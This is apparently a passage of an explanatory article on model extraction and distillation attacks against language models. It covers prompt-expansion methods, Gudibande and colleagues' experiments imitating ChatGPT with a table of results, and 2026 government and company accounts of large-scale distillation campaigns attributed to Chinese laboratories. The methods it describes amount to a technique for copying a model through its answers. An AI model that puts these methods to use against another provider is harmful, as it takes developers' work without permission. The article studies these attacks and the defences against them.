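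Attacks that use gradients to construct queries don't carry over directly to text, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. Jacobian-based augmentation relies on making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Generators that estimate the victim's gradient from tiny changes to an image face the same obstacle. Krishna and colleagues tried using gradients to choose replacement words, with limited success. Selecting queries from existing text avoids this problem, and Karmakar and Basu's selection rule improved on random choice for a news classifier.

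The benefit of semi-supervised learning is harder to judge here. BERT was pretrained on unlabeled text, so surrogates built on it already benefited from text that was never sent to the victim. Krishna and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues did not add unqueried text during their attacks, so their results do not show whether doing so would save as many queries as MixMatch did on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate started from scratch.

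### Expanding a list of instructions

Chatbots accept requests of almost any kind, so an attacker needs a varied set of prompts rather than sentences in one format. Attackers commonly write a few examples by hand and have a language model generate more, a technique developers also use to train their own models. *Self-Instruct* (2022) starts from 175 hand-written tasks, 25 of which are classification tasks, and reports that more varied seeds make the generated tasks better and more varied.

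Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, used a simple version to imitate ChatGPT's answers to factual questions:

1. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that Wikipedia can answer. One asks when the first Harry Potter film came out.
2. They put five randomly chosen pairs into a prompt that asked ChatGPT for similar questions with short answers.
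3. They discarded duplicates and repeated the process until they had 6,000 new examples.

ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answers, so one request could yield several training examples. There are only 252 ways to choose five pairs from ten, so most of the variety in the 6,000 examples must have come from random sampling during text generation and from the model's earlier training.

The prompt can also describe what the new examples should be like. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) includes a prompt that asks for 50 instructions about the format of an answer, written so that a short program can check whether an answer follows them. The prompt gives wanted and unwanted examples and forbids repeating the seeds.

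Generating new prompts from seed prompts resembles expanding a set of seed images, in that a few natural examples determine what the rest look like. If all the seeds are trivia questions, the new prompts will probably be trivia questions too, and the surrogate will learn little about writing code. In both methods, many new queries may also add almost no information beyond earlier ones.

Jacobian-based augmentation uses the surrogate's gradient and keeps every image close to its seed. A language model doesn't use that gradient, and it can go from a question about a film to one about a volcano while keeping the format, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text, just as a pre-trained image generator has learned from photographs. Counting only the ten seeds therefore understates how much natural data the method uses.

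### Broad and task-specific imitation

Gudibande and colleagues compared the 6,000 factual questions with a much broader collection of about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on public Discord servers. People had already posted all of this, so collecting it required no queries to ChatGPT. The researchers trained LLaMA, a public language model, on each set and tested it on Natural Questions. The scores are the percentages of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

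| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |
| *ChatGPT itself* | *31* | *31* |

The smaller, more relevant set closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA model and ChatGPT. The broad collection, with over ten times as many examples, made both models worse.

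Part of this difference probably comes from the form of the answers. The test requires an exact match, and the 6,000 examples have answers of a few words, while ChatGPT's conversational replies are long. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a conflict between conversational training data and the tests. The 6,000 examples probably also taught LLaMA to state briefly what it already knew, since 6,000 facts seem unlikely to teach a model the answers to thousands of different questions. This fits their view that this kind of training mainly brings out knowledge from pre-training.

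Human judges rated about 70% of the answers from the best model trained on the broad collection as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The surrogates had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also used one 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT contained a list in 83% of these cases. However, more of this data did not improve results on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, while a larger starting model did.

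Accuracy and agreement can differ more for a chatbot than for a classifier, because a chatbot can match another's tone and layout while getting the facts wrong. A single agreement score for a general-purpose chatbot would depend on which prompts the researcher chose and which features of the answers they compared.

These results date from 2023 and concern models with at most 13 billion parameters. Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work better with a stronger starting model, or with an enormous and more varied set of answers. They did not try using the victim model's judgments as rewards or choosing the queries by active learning.

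The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models. They say that DeepSeek used answers about reasoning and specialized subjects to train its V3 and R1 models, and that distillation made development much faster and cheaper for the companies involved.

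If the allegation is correct, the title of the 2023 paper is too pessimistic for developers who already have strong models. The paper's measurements would still stand, since they concerned weaker models and far less data. However, the allegation is a government's account of foreign competitors. Measuring the benefit would require comparing the same model trained with and without the distilled answers.

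### The companies' accounts of 2026

Developers of the largest commercial models have also published their own counts of activity they attribute to distillation. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, both from February 2026.

| Account by | Attributed to | Number | Subjects of the prompts |
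|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, politically sensitive questions |
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million exchanges | reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, images |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | coding by agents, tool use |
| Google | not named | over 100,000 prompts | reasoning in languages other than English, on many kinds of task |

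OpenAI described the practice in a letter to a US House committee, also in February. In the letter, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI alleged that Chinese companies had moved beyond collecting step-by-step reasoning and were now combining generated data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences.

Anthropic later reported larger numbers for Alibaba. Lawfare cites a letter in which the company counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The website of the local radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports a later count of more than 151 million between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

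In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that seven Chinese laboratories had been involved since February. It says such campaigns usually target agents, tool use, coding, data analysis and reasoning. It also alleges that some laboratories bought records of other people's conversations with American models. The prompts in such records come from real users, as in the ShareGPT collection, so the buyer does not have to write or generate them.

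These counts are not comparable with the query budgets in extraction experiments. A classification query returns one label, whereas an exchange with a coding agent may contain thousands of tokens and be one step in a longer job. The counts also describe how much text the accused companies allegedly collected and do not measure how closely any resulting model matches its source.

The subjects of the prompts are more informative. Anthropic describes prompts concentrated heavily on a few valuable skills, which makes them closer to the task-specific data in the 2023 experiment than to a random collection of conversations. Google infers from the breadth of the questions that the attacker wanted to reproduce reasoning across many tasks. Both companies had to infer the purpose from the prompts.

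DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China later publicly rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The Chinese government's reply does not address the companies' individual figures.
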